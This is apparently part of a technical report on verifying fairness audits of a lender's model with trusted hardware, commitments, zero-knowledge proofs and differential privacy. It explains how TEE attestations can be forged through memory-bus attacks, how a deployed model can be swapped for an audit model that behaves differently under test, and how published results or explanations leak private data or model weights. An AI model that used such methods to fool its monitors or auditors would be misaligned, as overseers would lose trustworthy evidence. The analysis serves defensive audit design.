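| Attack | Equipment cost | Products affected | What the attacker gained |
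|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Up to $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Secrets in enclave memory |
| Battering RAM (2025) | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Access to protected memory, including the power to alter it |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Intel attestation keys; a program's signing keys on AMD |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Control of protected machines and forged attestations on TDX; less on AMD |

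The cost estimates for the two DDR4 attacks come from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, puts that attack's hardware at under €50. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, cites an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of equipment and shows that hobbyists can build it from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. These figures exclude the months of expert work behind each attack, but De Meulemeester and colleagues have released their designs and code, so the next attacker will need less expertise.

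Intel and AMD do not plan to fix this vulnerability to physical attacks. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Both companies responded to the DDRop attack in the same way, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

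This is consistent with what the vendors promised. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's design, explains that the security model assumes whoever hosts the machine will not attack the hardware. Chuang and colleagues find that the problem is how people use TEEs, since many applications adopt them precisely to avoid trusting the operator. A regulator that installs a TEE monitor in a company's own data centre would make the same mistake.

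### Why server memory is more exposed

The first version of SGX ran on personal computers and protected at most 512 megabytes of memory. Its encryption changed with every write, and the processor could detect if someone had altered the memory (integrity) or restored an old copy (freshness). Detecting this requires a processor to keep extra records about the memory and check them on every read. Server TEEs protect up to a terabyte, and their designers dropped these protections to make that practical.

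Current server TEEs encrypt the same value at the same address to the same ciphertext until the key changes. Suppose the monitoring program copies the group labels of 1,000 applicants, one after another, into the same place in memory, and nothing else there changes. Someone watching the memory would see one ciphertext 600 times and another 400 times. If they knew group A was larger, they could work out every applicant's group without breaking the encryption.

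Without freshness, the processor also cannot tell current data from old data. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare the memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If the program stores "pass" and later tries to replace it with "fail", an attacker can block the second write, leaving the old "pass" in memory, where it still decrypts correctly.

The encryption engine is part of the processor's hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, microcode updates (vendor patches for the processor) cannot change it on current chips. Machines already in use will therefore stay vulnerable until their owners replace them with a better design, which does not yet exist for servers.

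### Attacks that use only software

Attackers can also break a TEE without touching the machine. In a software side-channel attack, another program on the same machine infers secrets from traces such as the protected program's timing or the order in which it uses memory. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) notes that Intel and AMD have issued fixes for the known variants, although others may remain undiscovered. An attestation report includes the machine's security version, so an auditor can refuse results from a machine that lacks the latest patch.

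Other software attacks go further than a side channel. Khandelwal's *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* describes two that let a malicious host read data inside virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP. Both need control of the hypervisor, and Mior also needs control of the BIOS, the software that starts the machine. According to XCA's *Mior* (2026), the Mior attack also lets the host change the protected memory and forge valid attestation reports. Cloud companies normally control the hypervisor and the BIOS, so keeping the lender away from the hardware does not prevent these attacks.

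A patch may also come too late. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracted the seed from which a chip derives its attestation keys. AMD could patch the vulnerability, but a stolen seed would remain compromised, so the only safe response is to stop accepting attestations from that chip.

### What a forged attestation makes possible

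TEE.fail provides direct evidence for the third premise. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, and could then sign any SGX or TDX report. They ran programs without TEE protection while still passing the attestation checks. They also presented an attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as their own.

A lender with such a key could forge a report without running the auditor's program, by signing a "pass" together with the program's measurement and the hashes of the real inputs. The auditor's random number would not prevent this, because the lender can include it in the forged report.

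If the lender forged the attestation report, the agency would be even worse off, because it encrypts its list with the public key in that report. The lender would have the matching private key and could read all 1,000 labels, so the forgery would break confidentiality as well as correct computation.

DDRop shows that the third premise is too narrow, since an attacker can get a false report without stealing a key. De Meulemeester and colleagues changed the stored measurement of a virtual machine they controlled, and the genuine hardware then signed the false value. TDX's optional mode with stronger integrity protection stops the attacker from tampering with other customers' virtual machines but does not prevent this forgery.

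Attestation alone therefore does not answer the objection. The replies all add another safeguard, such as an independent host, a seal on the machine or a penalty for cheating.

### Independent hosts and known machines

The most natural response is to run the monitor on a third party's machines. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company has no stake in the result and would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its own hardware. The auditor would only have to trust the company not to tamper with the hardware, because the TEE still protects against the company's software.

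This is a good argument about the company but a weaker one about its employees, because a technician who takes a bribe does not bear the company's losses. It also fails if a government orders the company to cooperate.

The auditor also needs to know that the monitor runs on the third party's machines. Rezabek and colleagues propose combining the processor's attestation report with a signed statement from a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security component that the cloud company certifies. Both include measurements of the software that started on the machine, and the verifier checks that the measurements match. This prevents the lender from pairing a report from a machine in its basement with a TPM statement from the cloud. But the method relies on the processor's report being impossible to forge, and TEE.fail made forgery possible.

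*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a simpler check that also works against stolen keys. Every processor with a TEE has a unique ID, and the organisation that runs the data centre signs a certificate for the ID of each processor it owns. The verifier checks that the ID in the attestation matches one of these certificates. A key stolen from a chip elsewhere will fail, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the ID of the chip it came from. In Sakurai's tests on Intel machines, the check added about five milliseconds, compared with the 300 to 550 milliseconds Sakurai cites for obtaining a TPM statement.

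Intel offers a similar certificate for its own chips, and AMD lets registered cloud companies use an attestation key that identifies them. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Adding a machine requires a majority vote and checks such as a visit by members.

Knowing which machine a TEE runs on also helps with a weakness in how clients connect to TEEs. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, covered in SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, found that an attacker can silently redirect an attested connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented these relay attacks. Sakurai argues that redirection does little harm if the verifier accepts only machines that attackers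 cannot physically reach.

Sakurai's claim that a verifier can confirm that a machine "resides in a secure environment" is too strong. A matching ID shows only that an organisation registered the chip and has not withdrawn the certificate. Someone could still have moved the chip out of the building or tampered with it. If the lender signs certificates for its own servers, the auditor cannot use the check to find out whether the lender attacked them.

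### Seals, revocation and several vendors

A tamper-evident enclosure, such as a sealed case with sensors, protects the lender's own servers more directly. The published attacks all require someone to install an interposer, and a good seal would show that the case had been opened, even for a few minutes. The regulator would have to inspect the machine before sealing it, check the seal regularly, and send someone whenever a memory module needed replacing. If the seal is broken, the regulator can cancel the past month's results, but the lender may already have copied the agency's list.

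Revocation also works only after someone discovers that a key has been stolen. Once someone reports the theft, the chip maker can cancel the key's certificate, and verifiers will reject later reports signed with that key. Sakurai notes that this can take time and that an organisation can withdraw its own certificate for the machine faster. Chuang and colleagues obtained their key from a machine that appeared fully up to date, so the usual checks would not have revealed the problem.

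Schnabl and colleagues' idea of using chips from several vendors is another answer, at least for verdicts, if the auditor accepts a result only when all the chips agree. The replication-crisis paper argues that a compromised Intel supply chain would not invalidate attestations from AMD hardware, or vice versa.

The reply is weaker against physical attacks, because Intel and AMD both left freshness out of their server designs, and TEE.fail and DDRop affected both. Against such attacks, having different owners matters more than having different vendors. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone tampers with any given machine. If an Intel machine and an AMD machine have unrelated owners, the chance that both are compromised may be close to 1%. If both are in the lender's server room, it may be close to 10%, because anyone who can reach one can reach the other.

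### Whether raising the cost is enough

Many monitors only need to make cheating unprofitable on average. Suppose a failed check would cost the lender €1 million and proven fraud would cost it €20 million. Cheating pays only if the lender thinks the chance of getting caught is below 5%. The parts for an interposer may cost less than $200, but the lender also needs skilled people who will stay silent, and it risks leaving physical evidence. The replication-crisis paper likewise concludes that known flaws in TEEs should not prevent their use for verifying academic research.

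The lender can also cheat without touching any hardware, by reporting false approvals. While that is possible, better memory protection would do little to prevent a false verdict.

The argument is much weaker for secrets, because a penalty deters little if nobody is likely to notice the offence. A false verdict may conflict with complaints from applicants or with a later inspection, but someone can copy data without changing any result. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that in one DDRop demonstration, researchers copied a virtual machine's memory and then restored its original state, so that it showed no sign of tampering.

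### A monitor on a rented cloud machine

A TEE is a reasonable choice if the lender's check runs at an independent cloud company. The auditor should accept only chips that the cloud company has certified, require current patches, and have the company revoke the certificates of machines it retires. The remaining risk comes mainly from dishonest employees, undiscovered software flaws and government orders. The agency might accept that risk for a list of applicants' ethnic groups if the cloud company has no interest in the result, but it should be more cautious if the company also owns the lender.

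### A regulator in a company's own data centre

The company under investigation owns the machines, can tamper with them for as long as it likes, and gains from a false result. Proof of location does not help, because the regulator already knows where the machines are, and the problem is that the company controls that place. KNOX excludes physical attacks from its threat model, so its guarantees would not hold against such a company.

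For the weekly check, the regulator can avoid the problem by moving the calculation to an independent host or using multiparty computation, since both options require only two short lists. Avoiding it is much harder for a large model that runs on hundreds of GPUs and that the company refuses to send elsewhere. The regulator would then need sealed machines, its own inspectors and legal power to treat a broken seal as a failed check. Without these, it should treat an attested result as a statement by the company, which is still useful because the company can face penalties if the statement proves false.

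### States monitoring one another

States might use attested hardware to verify that a rival is keeping to an agreement on AI development. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that could report their location, how a cluster is connected or how much computation a training run used. It lists tamper resistance as an open problem and says that chips may have to withstand attacks by states. The report grew out of a workshop in August 2024, before any of the four attacks above.

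The economic argument has little force against a government, to which the difference between $159 and $170,000 does not matter. A government can also order a data centre to give it access, and it has no fine to fear. Trust in the chip maker is also a problem. O'Gara and colleagues note that a few companies dominate the supply of AI chips, mostly in countries allied with the United States. A rival state would have to believe that the US government could not pressure such a company into certifying false keys, and the United States would have to believe that the rival had not tampered with the machines in its own buildings.

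Inspections can help, but sampling works poorly when one compromised machine is enough. If inspectors examine 50 of 1,000 machines at random and can recognise any tampering, they have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of 20 altered machines, but only a 5% chance of finding a single one. Checking chip IDs would limit a state with one stolen key to forging reports in that chip's name. Even so, neither side could safely rely on attestation as its main evidence. An agreement would need inspectors from both sides to seal the machines and return to check them.

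## Proving that the monitored system is the deployed one

A lender could cheat a correctly executed audit by keeping two models, without attacking the audit's cryptography or hardware. For example, its production model might approve 50% of group A and 40% of group B, while its audit model approves 46% of both. Each week, the lender would run all 1,000 applications through both models, send customers the production model's decisions, and give the monitor the audit model's. The monitor would find no gap in approval rates, and the lender would pass.

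If the audit model differs from the deployed one, multiparty computation, homomorphic encryption and a TEE would each process the audit model's decisions correctly, but none of them would reveal that the decisions came from a different model. If the auditor ran the audit model inside an enclave and measured it directly, the result would also be right, but only for a model that customers never use.

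*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) calls this weakness the "deployment integrity gap" and compares it to the 2015 Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software behaved differently under test conditions than on the road. To close the gap, the lender has to commit to one model without revealing it, then show that everything the monitor measures came from that model.

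### Commitments

A cryptographic commitment lets the lender fix its choice of model without revealing it. The lender publishes a short value, for example a hash of the model together with a secret random number. It can later open the commitment by revealing the model and the number, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that it matches. The commitment must be hiding, meaning that the published value reveals nothing about the model, and binding, meaning that the lender cannot feasibly find a different model that fits the same value.

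The lender can also use a Merkle tree to commit to a long list and open one entry at a time. It commits to each of its 1,000 decisions separately, hashes the commitments in pairs, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left. To open a single decision, it reveals the decision, its random number and ten hashes, one from each level of the tree. Anyone can recompute the root from these, and the other 999 decisions stay hidden.

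In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) call a commitment scheme for such lists binding if an efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of producing one commitment and two valid openings that disagree about the same entry. In a Merkle tree, an attacker who did this would have found two different inputs with the same hash, which a good hash function makes infeasible.

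A commitment doesn't prevent the fraud with two models, because the lender can simply commit to the audit model. Four further things have to be true:

1. The training data that the lender declared produced the committed weights, the numbers a model learns in training.
2. Those weights made the decisions that customers received.
3. The lender's log contains all of those decisions, unaltered.
4. The monitor measured that log.

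### From training data to weights

A regulator may want to check that the training data included enough people from each group, or that the lender left out postcodes. The weights alone don't show this. One solution is attested training, in which the lender trains the model inside a TEE and the hardware signs hashes of the data, the settings and the finished model.

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, built such a system with Intel SGX. It uses four kinds of enclave:

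- The dataset enclave measures a property of the training data, such as the ratio of men to women, and signs it with a hash of the data.
- The training enclave trains the model and signs the hashes of the data, the settings and the model.
- The metric enclave measures accuracy, fairness or robustness on a test set and signs the score with hashes of the model and the test set.
- The inference enclave runs the model on one input and signs hashes of the input, the model and the output.

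A verifier connects these statements by matching hashes. If the same data hash appears in the first two statements and the same model hash appears in the second and third, the model with that fairness score came from data with that ratio. In the paper's example, the fairness metric is the difference between two groups' rates of unfavourable decisions, which for the lender equals the gap in approval rates.

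The verifier also needs a list of the programs it accepts for each type of claim, because a genuine enclave will attest any program it runs, including one that outputs made-up fairness scores.

Duddu and colleagues tested six models with between 12,290 and 14.7 million parameters. Language models are far larger, and their training data may not fit into protected memory. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach to language models, using Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. A large dataset stays on an ordinary disk, and the program reads records from it in random order. But the operator controls the disk and could supply one version of the data for hashing and another for training.

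The program therefore hashes each record as it reads it. It treats the hashes as numbers, multiplies them together, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, so the order of the records doesn't affect the result. If three records have hashes 3, 5 and 7 and the divisor is 101, the product is 105 and the remainder is 4. If the operator swaps the last record for one whose hash is 8, the remainder is 19. The real divisor is so large that nobody can feasibly find a different set of records with the same remainder. Each hash also covers the position the program requested, so the operator cannot influence the model by reordering the data, for example by returning record 12 when the program requests record 3.

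Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead below 11% for common operations, compared with doing the same work in TDX without the measurements. The overhead can be much higher when data is read from disk. Computing statistics on a large collection of novels took 577 minutes instead of 332, an increase of 74%. The paper gives 42.5% because it divides the extra time by the new total. When the same data fitted into memory, the measurements added about four seconds to 339 minutes. They tested training on GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, and fine-tuning on models with up to 8 billion.

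Attested training does not prevent two kinds of cheating, even if the hardware is sound. If the lender's staff recorded reliable borrowers in group B as defaulters, the model would learn from these false labels and every attestation would still be correct. Duddu and colleagues rely on certificates from trusted outside organisations to establish where data came from. The lender could also train 50 models and present only the one with the best score. The regulator can make this harder by supplying the test set and keeping it secret until the lender has committed to a model.

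Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks, so a lender that trains on its own servers could still forge the attestations.

### From weights to customers' decisions

To show which model decides real applications, the lender can run that model in a TEE too. For each application, the hardware signs hashes of the application, the model and the decision. If the lender switches to another model, the model hash no longer matches the one in the audit. For a chatbot, Chantasantitam and colleagues also include a hash of the earlier conversation, since the reply depends on it.

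The signed statement has to cover the model as well as the program around it. In Jin and colleagues' proof-of-guardrail system, the attestation covers the guardrail but not the developer's private agent, so a user cannot tell whether the developer has replaced the agent. A lender's program would have to hash the model when loading it and include that hash in every signed decision. The weights would still remain secret.

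The lender can also cheat outside the enclave. It could enter a lower income than the applicant stated, or reject someone the model approved. A manager may have good reasons to overrule the model, but the fairness check then has to use the final decision. The lender could also use the attested model for some customers and a different one for the rest. An auditor who sees only the attested decisions cannot detect any of this, but the applicants know what they wrote in their applications and what answer they received.

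### From customers' decisions to the log

The lender can give each applicant a signed receipt that contains the decision, the date, a commitment to the application and the commitment to the model. The signature prevents the lender from later denying that it made the decision. The lender also enters these details in a log and links the entries with hashes, as KNOX does in its execution graph. Scaramuzza and colleagues suggest that one way to close the deployment integrity gap is to use a hash chain of this kind that covers every input and output and is linked to the model commitment.

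Each week, the lender publishes the latest hash in the chain and the root of a Merkle tree of the week's decisions in one place that everybody can see. This prevents the lender from showing one log to customers and another to the auditor. An applicant can then use the ten hashes described above to check that the log contains the decision on their receipt, without seeing anyone else's entry.

Receipts defend against the forgery that none of the three techniques could detect, in which the lender reports 20 rejected applicants from group B as approved. Those 20 people have receipts that contradict the log. A hash chain alone would not help, because the lender could enter the false decisions from the start.

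The lender could instead leave people out. If it omits 45 rejected applicants from group B, the log shows 160 approvals out of 355, or 45.1%, and the gap falls just below five points. A hash chain reveals the removal of an existing entry but not the absence of one that the lender never made. Whether anyone notices depends on how many applicants check their receipts:

| Share of applicants who check | Chance of detecting 20 false approvals | Chance of detecting 45 omissions |
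|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 36% |
| 5% | 64% | 90% |

These figures are for one week and assume that rejected applicants check as often as others and that the lender cannot predict who will check. If 1% of applicants check, a lender that reported 20 false approvals every week would have a 55% chance of being caught within four weeks. Few people would check by hand, but an app or a consumer organisation could check for them. In Jin and colleagues' demonstration, users of a bot on the messaging service Telegram could request the attestation in the chat.

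Receipts don't help people who never get one. The lender could turn someone away by telephone before they apply, or claim that it never received the form. An independent application portal could issue a receipt on submission and report the weekly total to the auditor, who would notice if the log had 955 entries instead of 1,000. The agency's list would reveal the same discrepancy, but only if the agency doesn't get the names from the lender.

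### From the log to the monitor

The monitor must also check that its input is the published log. This is easy in a TEE, because the program can recompute the root from the decisions and random numbers it receives and stop if the root differs from the published one. The lender must publish the root before the check begins, or it could choose log contents that would pass.

With multiparty computation, only the lender may see the decisions, so the parties would have to recompute the hashes on secret shares. A standard hash function takes tens of thousands of single-bit operations. The fairness check needs only one multiplication per applicant, so verifying the input this way would take far more computation than the check itself.

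Arc, a system by Lycklama and colleagues, uses commitments to produce short receipts for machine-learning computations. According to Scaramuzza and colleagues, Arc is up to 10,000 times faster than approaches based on hashing. This suggests that binding a computation to its inputs need not be the slowest step. But the figure is a best case and a ratio, so it doesn't give the time for a model of any particular size.

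With homomorphic encryption, the lender's zero-knowledge proof of correct calculation would also have to show that it used the committed decisions.

### Zero-knowledge proofs without trusted hardware

Zero-knowledge proofs can also replace attestation, so nobody has to trust a chip maker. For a single loan application, the lender would prove that it knows weights that match the published commitment and give the application the reported score, without revealing the weights.

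1. Software converts the model into an arithmetic circuit, a long list of additions and multiplications on a clock whose number of positions is a huge prime.
2. The lender runs the circuit and records every intermediate result.
3. It encodes this record in polynomials that satisfy certain equations only if every step is correct, and commits to them.
4. The verifier picks a random point, and the lender reveals the polynomials' values there, with proof that they match the commitment.
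5. The verifier checks that the equations hold at that point.

Checking one random point is enough because two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, and the point is chosen from about 10⁷⁶ possibilities. A false record would therefore almost certainly fail. Random numbers mixed into the polynomials prevent the disclosed values from revealing the weights. In practice, a hash of the lender's messages determines the random point, so the proof is a file that an auditor can check months later without contacting the lender.

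Neural networks also use steps that are not additions or multiplications, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The lender proves these steps by showing that each input and output appear together in a fixed table. The circuit also works with whole numbers, so the software must round the weights. Scaramuzza and colleagues report a resulting error of up to one part in a thousand, which could change the decision for a borderline applicant. The lender can avoid a mismatch by using the rounded model for its real decisions.

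### Proof times for small models

Scaramuzza and colleagues built auditing software called ZKMLOps around two existing proof systems, Halo2 and Groth16, and tested it on a workstation with an Apple M4 Pro processor. The times are for a proof about one model output.

| Model | Proof system | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, income data | Halo2 | 110 | 0.61 s | 0.16 s | 33 KB |
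| Logistic regression, income data | Groth16 | 110 | 0.41 s | 0.33 s | 21 KB |
| Small neural network, credit data | Halo2 | 7,800 | 0.74 s | 0.15 s | 21 KB |
| MobileNet-v2, images (five sizes) | Halo2 | 415,000 to 3.5 million | 7.7–7.9 s | – | – |

Running the small neural network without a proof takes 6.7 millionths of a second, and the proof takes about 110,000 times as long. This is still practical for the lender, because proving all 1,000 of a week's decisions one after another would take about 12 minutes.

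Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend full proofs for audits of individual decisions on request, and they stress that their proofs don't show which model is in production. But if the lender has to attach a proof to every decision, each customer can confirm that the committed model made theirs. A lender with a small model could therefore prove, without a TEE, that the committed model is the deployed one, provided that customers or the auditor reject any decision without a valid proof.

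The MobileNet figures need more caution, and it would be unwise to conclude from them that proving time hardly depends on model size. The largest version performs about 30 times as many multiplications as the smallest, yet their proving times are almost the same. Scaramuzza and colleagues explain that the software pads each circuit to a power of two and chose the same size for all five versions. But if circuit size grows with the number of multiplications, a much smaller power of two should have been enough for the smallest version. The researchers also ran each version only once.

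Proofs of training require much more computation, because the circuit has to include every update to the weights. Duddu and colleagues cite a system for logistic regression that needed 72 seconds for one pass through 262,144 records with 1,024 attributes each. They chose TEEs partly because such proofs did not extend efficiently to neural networks.

Both zero-knowledge proof systems in the study require trust in a one-off setup that uses secret random numbers, because anyone who kept these numbers could forge proofs. Scaramuzza and colleagues accept such a setup only if the public can observe it. A sufficiently large quantum computer could also break both systems. STARKs, another family of proofs, avoid both problems by relying on hash functions, but they are larger and take longer to check.

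### When the check needs a physician or a laboratory

A computer can calculate an approval gap, but some monitoring requires human judgement or a physical test. A reviewer may have to decide whether the lender's stated reason for a rejection fits the applicant's file. Chiesa and colleagues describe an AI system that concludes from an employee's medical records that the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to know that this is right but should not see the records, and a physician must assess them to check it. In another of their examples, a company wants to show a partner that a molecule designed by AI has certain properties without revealing its structure. Only a laboratory test can confirm those properties.

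They model the physician or the laboratory as an oracle, a function that the parties can query but cannot inspect. The AI system, as the prover, holds the confidential data and must convince a verifier, who can also query the oracle, that the data pass a check. Their main theorem is that no protocol can do this for every check that uses the oracle while keeping the data secret. This holds even if the verifier can take much longer than the check itself takes, and even if secrecy means only that the verifier cannot recover a complete set of data that would pass the check.

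In a simplified version of the proof, the prover claims to know a molecule that passes all 20 tests. There are 2²⁰ possible molecules, about a million, and a coin toss determines the result of each test on each molecule.

1. With a probability of about 37%, no molecule passes all the tests, and the claim is false.
2. In that case, a cheating prover can pick a molecule at random, pretend that it passed everything, and otherwise do exactly what an honest prover would do.
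3. The verifier receives the same messages as it would if that molecule really had passed. The only way to notice the difference is to ask the oracle about that molecule.
4. A verifier that reliably rejects false claims therefore has to ask about the prover's molecule, and to do so it must know the structure. An honest prover's secret leaks in the same way.

In the general result, the probabilities of rejecting a true claim, accepting a false one and revealing the secret must add up to at least about 37%, so at least one of them is too high for practical use.

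The theorem also covers debate, in which one AI system challenges another's claims in front of a judge. If both systems have the secret, a dishonest one can pass it to the judge. If only one has it, the judge and challenger together are in the same position as the single verifier.

No general method can keep the data secret whatever the outside judgement is, but the result leaves open whether particular checks involving a physician or a laboratory can. It assumes that the oracle's answers are random, so that one answer gives no information about another. Real toxicity depends on chemistry, and physicians follow guidelines, so real answers have patterns that a protocol for a particular check might be able to use. Some checks may also need outside judgement only on material that isn't secret.

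Chiesa and colleagues also show how to avoid the problem if the physician or laboratory signs each answer together with the question. The prover runs the check, collects the signed answers and keeps them secret. It then proves in zero knowledge that it has confidential data and a set of answers for which the check succeeds and every signature is valid. Verifying a signature is an ordinary computation, so the verifier never has to contact the physician or laboratory. The method works for every check of this kind and assumes only that hash functions exist for which nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. The verifier's work grows very slowly with the length of the check. Chiesa and colleagues prove that such a system is possible but give no running times.

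A monitor could use this for the lender's rejections. The reviewer would read each file and sign a judgement, and the auditor would get a proof that, say, at least 95% of the reasons were adequate, without seeing any files. But the applicants would have to trust the reviewer to keep their data private, and the auditor would have to trust the reviewer to sign only genuine judgements.

Unlike the oracle in the theorem, human reviewers can give different answers to the same question, so a lender could send one file to five reviewers and use only the most favourable signed answer. To prevent this, the auditor should assign the reviewers and require the lender to log each request before the answer arrives. A signature also doesn't show that the file was complete, or that a sample sent to a laboratory came from the product on sale. Reviewers would have to get files directly from applicants, and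 laboratories collect their own samples.

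## What repeated results reveal over time

Commitments and receipts help ensure that the monitor measures the lender's real decisions, and secure computation keeps the inputs secret, but people can still infer private information from the published results. Suppose the monitor reports that the lender approved 300 of the 600 applicants in group A. One applicant then withdraws from the check, and the monitor publishes a corrected figure of 299 out of 599. Anyone who knows who withdrew can tell that this person belongs to group A and that the lender had approved the application. If the lender had rejected it, the new figure would have been 300 out of 599.

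Subtracting one published figure from another can reveal the data that changed between them, which statisticians call differencing. It doesn't require breaking any encryption or hardware. The standard definition of security only requires a protocol to reveal no more than an honest third party would, and that party would have announced the same two figures.

### Exact results and bare alarms

Publishing only the fairness gap can still reveal a person's group. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) describes a company whose compliance team holds everyone's group labels, while the developers may only ask for a model's fairness gap. The developers can find out one person's group by submitting two models that differ only in their decision about that person. In the lending example, changing one rejection to an approval raises the gap from 10 points to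 10.17 if the applicant belongs to group A, and lowers it to 9.75 if the applicant belongs to group B.

Hamman and colleagues prove that developers can recover all the labels with about as many queries as there are people, and with far fewer if one group is much smaller than the other, so small minorities are the most exposed. The weekly check gives the lender less opportunity to do this, because each week's gap covers new applicants and the auditor can refuse to repeat the check with altered decisions. The danger is greater if the monitor assesses the same customers every week, since two results may then differ by only a few people.

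An alarm alone reveals at most one bit a week, which is why some multiparty protocols reveal nothing else. A year of verdicts contains at most 52 bits, while the group labels of a single week's 1,000 applicants contain about 970. The verdicts can therefore reveal only a small part of the labels, but that part may be what someone wants to know. Suppose the lender just passes with approval rates of 50% for group A and 45% for group B. Approving one more person would set off the alarm if that person is in group A but not if they are in group B, so the result would reveal their group. To exploit this, the lender would need to know that the gap was exactly at the limit and have a second run on the same applicants.

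A lender can find a secret limit by submitting invented data. If the limit has 200 possible values, eight verdicts are enough, because each one can halve the number of values left.

The regulator also learns very little from an alarm. Gaps of zero and 4.9 points both pass, so the regulator cannot see a gap growing until it crosses the limit.

### What explanations reveal about the model

Explanations contain far more than one bit. A gradient explanation, for example, gives a number for each input that shows how much the model's score changes when that input changes slightly. If the model is a weighted sum of its inputs, these numbers are the weights, so one explanation reveals them all.

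Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one experiment, a copy of a network that recognises handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only the predicted digit. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) reports an attack that copies decision trees using counterfactual explanations, which show a rejected applicant a similar application that would have succeeded. The copies agree perfectly with the originals.

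But Oksuz and colleagues also conclude that no type of explanation is unsafe in every setting. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much LIME and SHAP help an attacker copy models for tabular data. The attacker sends altered records to the model and trains a copy on the answers. Across six datasets and five types of model, altering the features that SHAP ranked highest worked no better on average than altering random ones.

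LIME helped more in some cases. It divides a feature such as income into ranges and reveals their boundaries, which gives the attacker useful values to try. This raised the copy's agreement with the original by up to 41 percentage points. But by default LIME sets the boundaries at the quartiles of its reference data, so they reveal nothing about the model. Attackers who calculated boundaries from their own data usually did just as well.

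Hiding the explanations would therefore not prevent this sort of copying. Limiting queries may be more effective. In the attacks, the attacker had up to 1,000 queries, similar data, knowledge of the model type and access to the model's probabilities. A loan applicant who sends one form and receives a yes or no has much less, but an auditor with a query interface may have all of these.

### What explanations reveal about the training data

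An attacker may also use membership inference to learn whether the lender trained its model on a particular person's record, which would show that the person had once been a customer. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) found in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* that gradient explanations can reveal whether a record was in the training data.

*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih et al., 2026) measured this leakage for 15 explanation methods on three image datasets. The table shows the share of training images that the attack identified from the explanations alone when it was set to misidentify only one in 1,000 of the images the model had not trained on.

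| Method | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | GTSRB (traffic signs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5.0% | 11.8% | 28.8% |
| LIME | 10.3% | 10.5% | 21.5% |

These figures are close to a worst case. Ben Hmida and colleagues ran each attack 20 times and reported the best result. They also developed the attack using training images and other images from different sources, so it may partly have learned to tell the sources apart. When all the images came from a single source, it identified only about 0.4% of the CIFAR-10 training images with either method, compared with 0.1% by chance. This result fits better with the 2025 review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which found that methods that alter the input, such as LIME and SHAP, are comparatively resistant to membership inference.

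Changing the settings of the explanation methods, for example by dividing each image into fewer areas, greatly reduced the leakage. For SHAP, the three shares fell to 0%, 0.06% and 0.29%. But Ben Hmida and colleagues chose the settings by testing them against their own attack, so a different attack might still succeed. They acknowledge that this testing gives no formal guarantee.

### Differential privacy

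Differential privacy does give a formal guarantee, and it holds whatever method the attacker uses. The monitor adds random noise to its results so that no single person's data can change the probability of any result by much. Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010), in *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*, define it as follows. A randomised program *M* gives ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record and any set *S* of possible results,

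Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, the probability of any result changes by a factor of at most 1.105. If someone thought there was a 50% chance that the lender had approved the person who withdrew, seeing one result could raise their estimate to at most 52.5%, or 73% if ε is 1. Dwork and colleagues call the choice of ε a social question and mention values from 0.01 to about 1.1.

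The usual method for a count is to add noise from the Laplace distribution. Its density at *z* is proportional to exp(−|*z*|/*b*), where *b* is the scale, and its standard deviation is √2 times *b*. A scale of 1/ε is enough because one person changes a count by at most 1, and shifting the distribution by 1 then changes the density at any point by a factor of at most exp(ε). With an ε of 0.1, the published number of approvals in group A would typically differ from 300 by about 14, which hides the difference between 300 and 299.

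The noise has to come from inside the protected computation. If the lender generated it, the lender could subtract it again.

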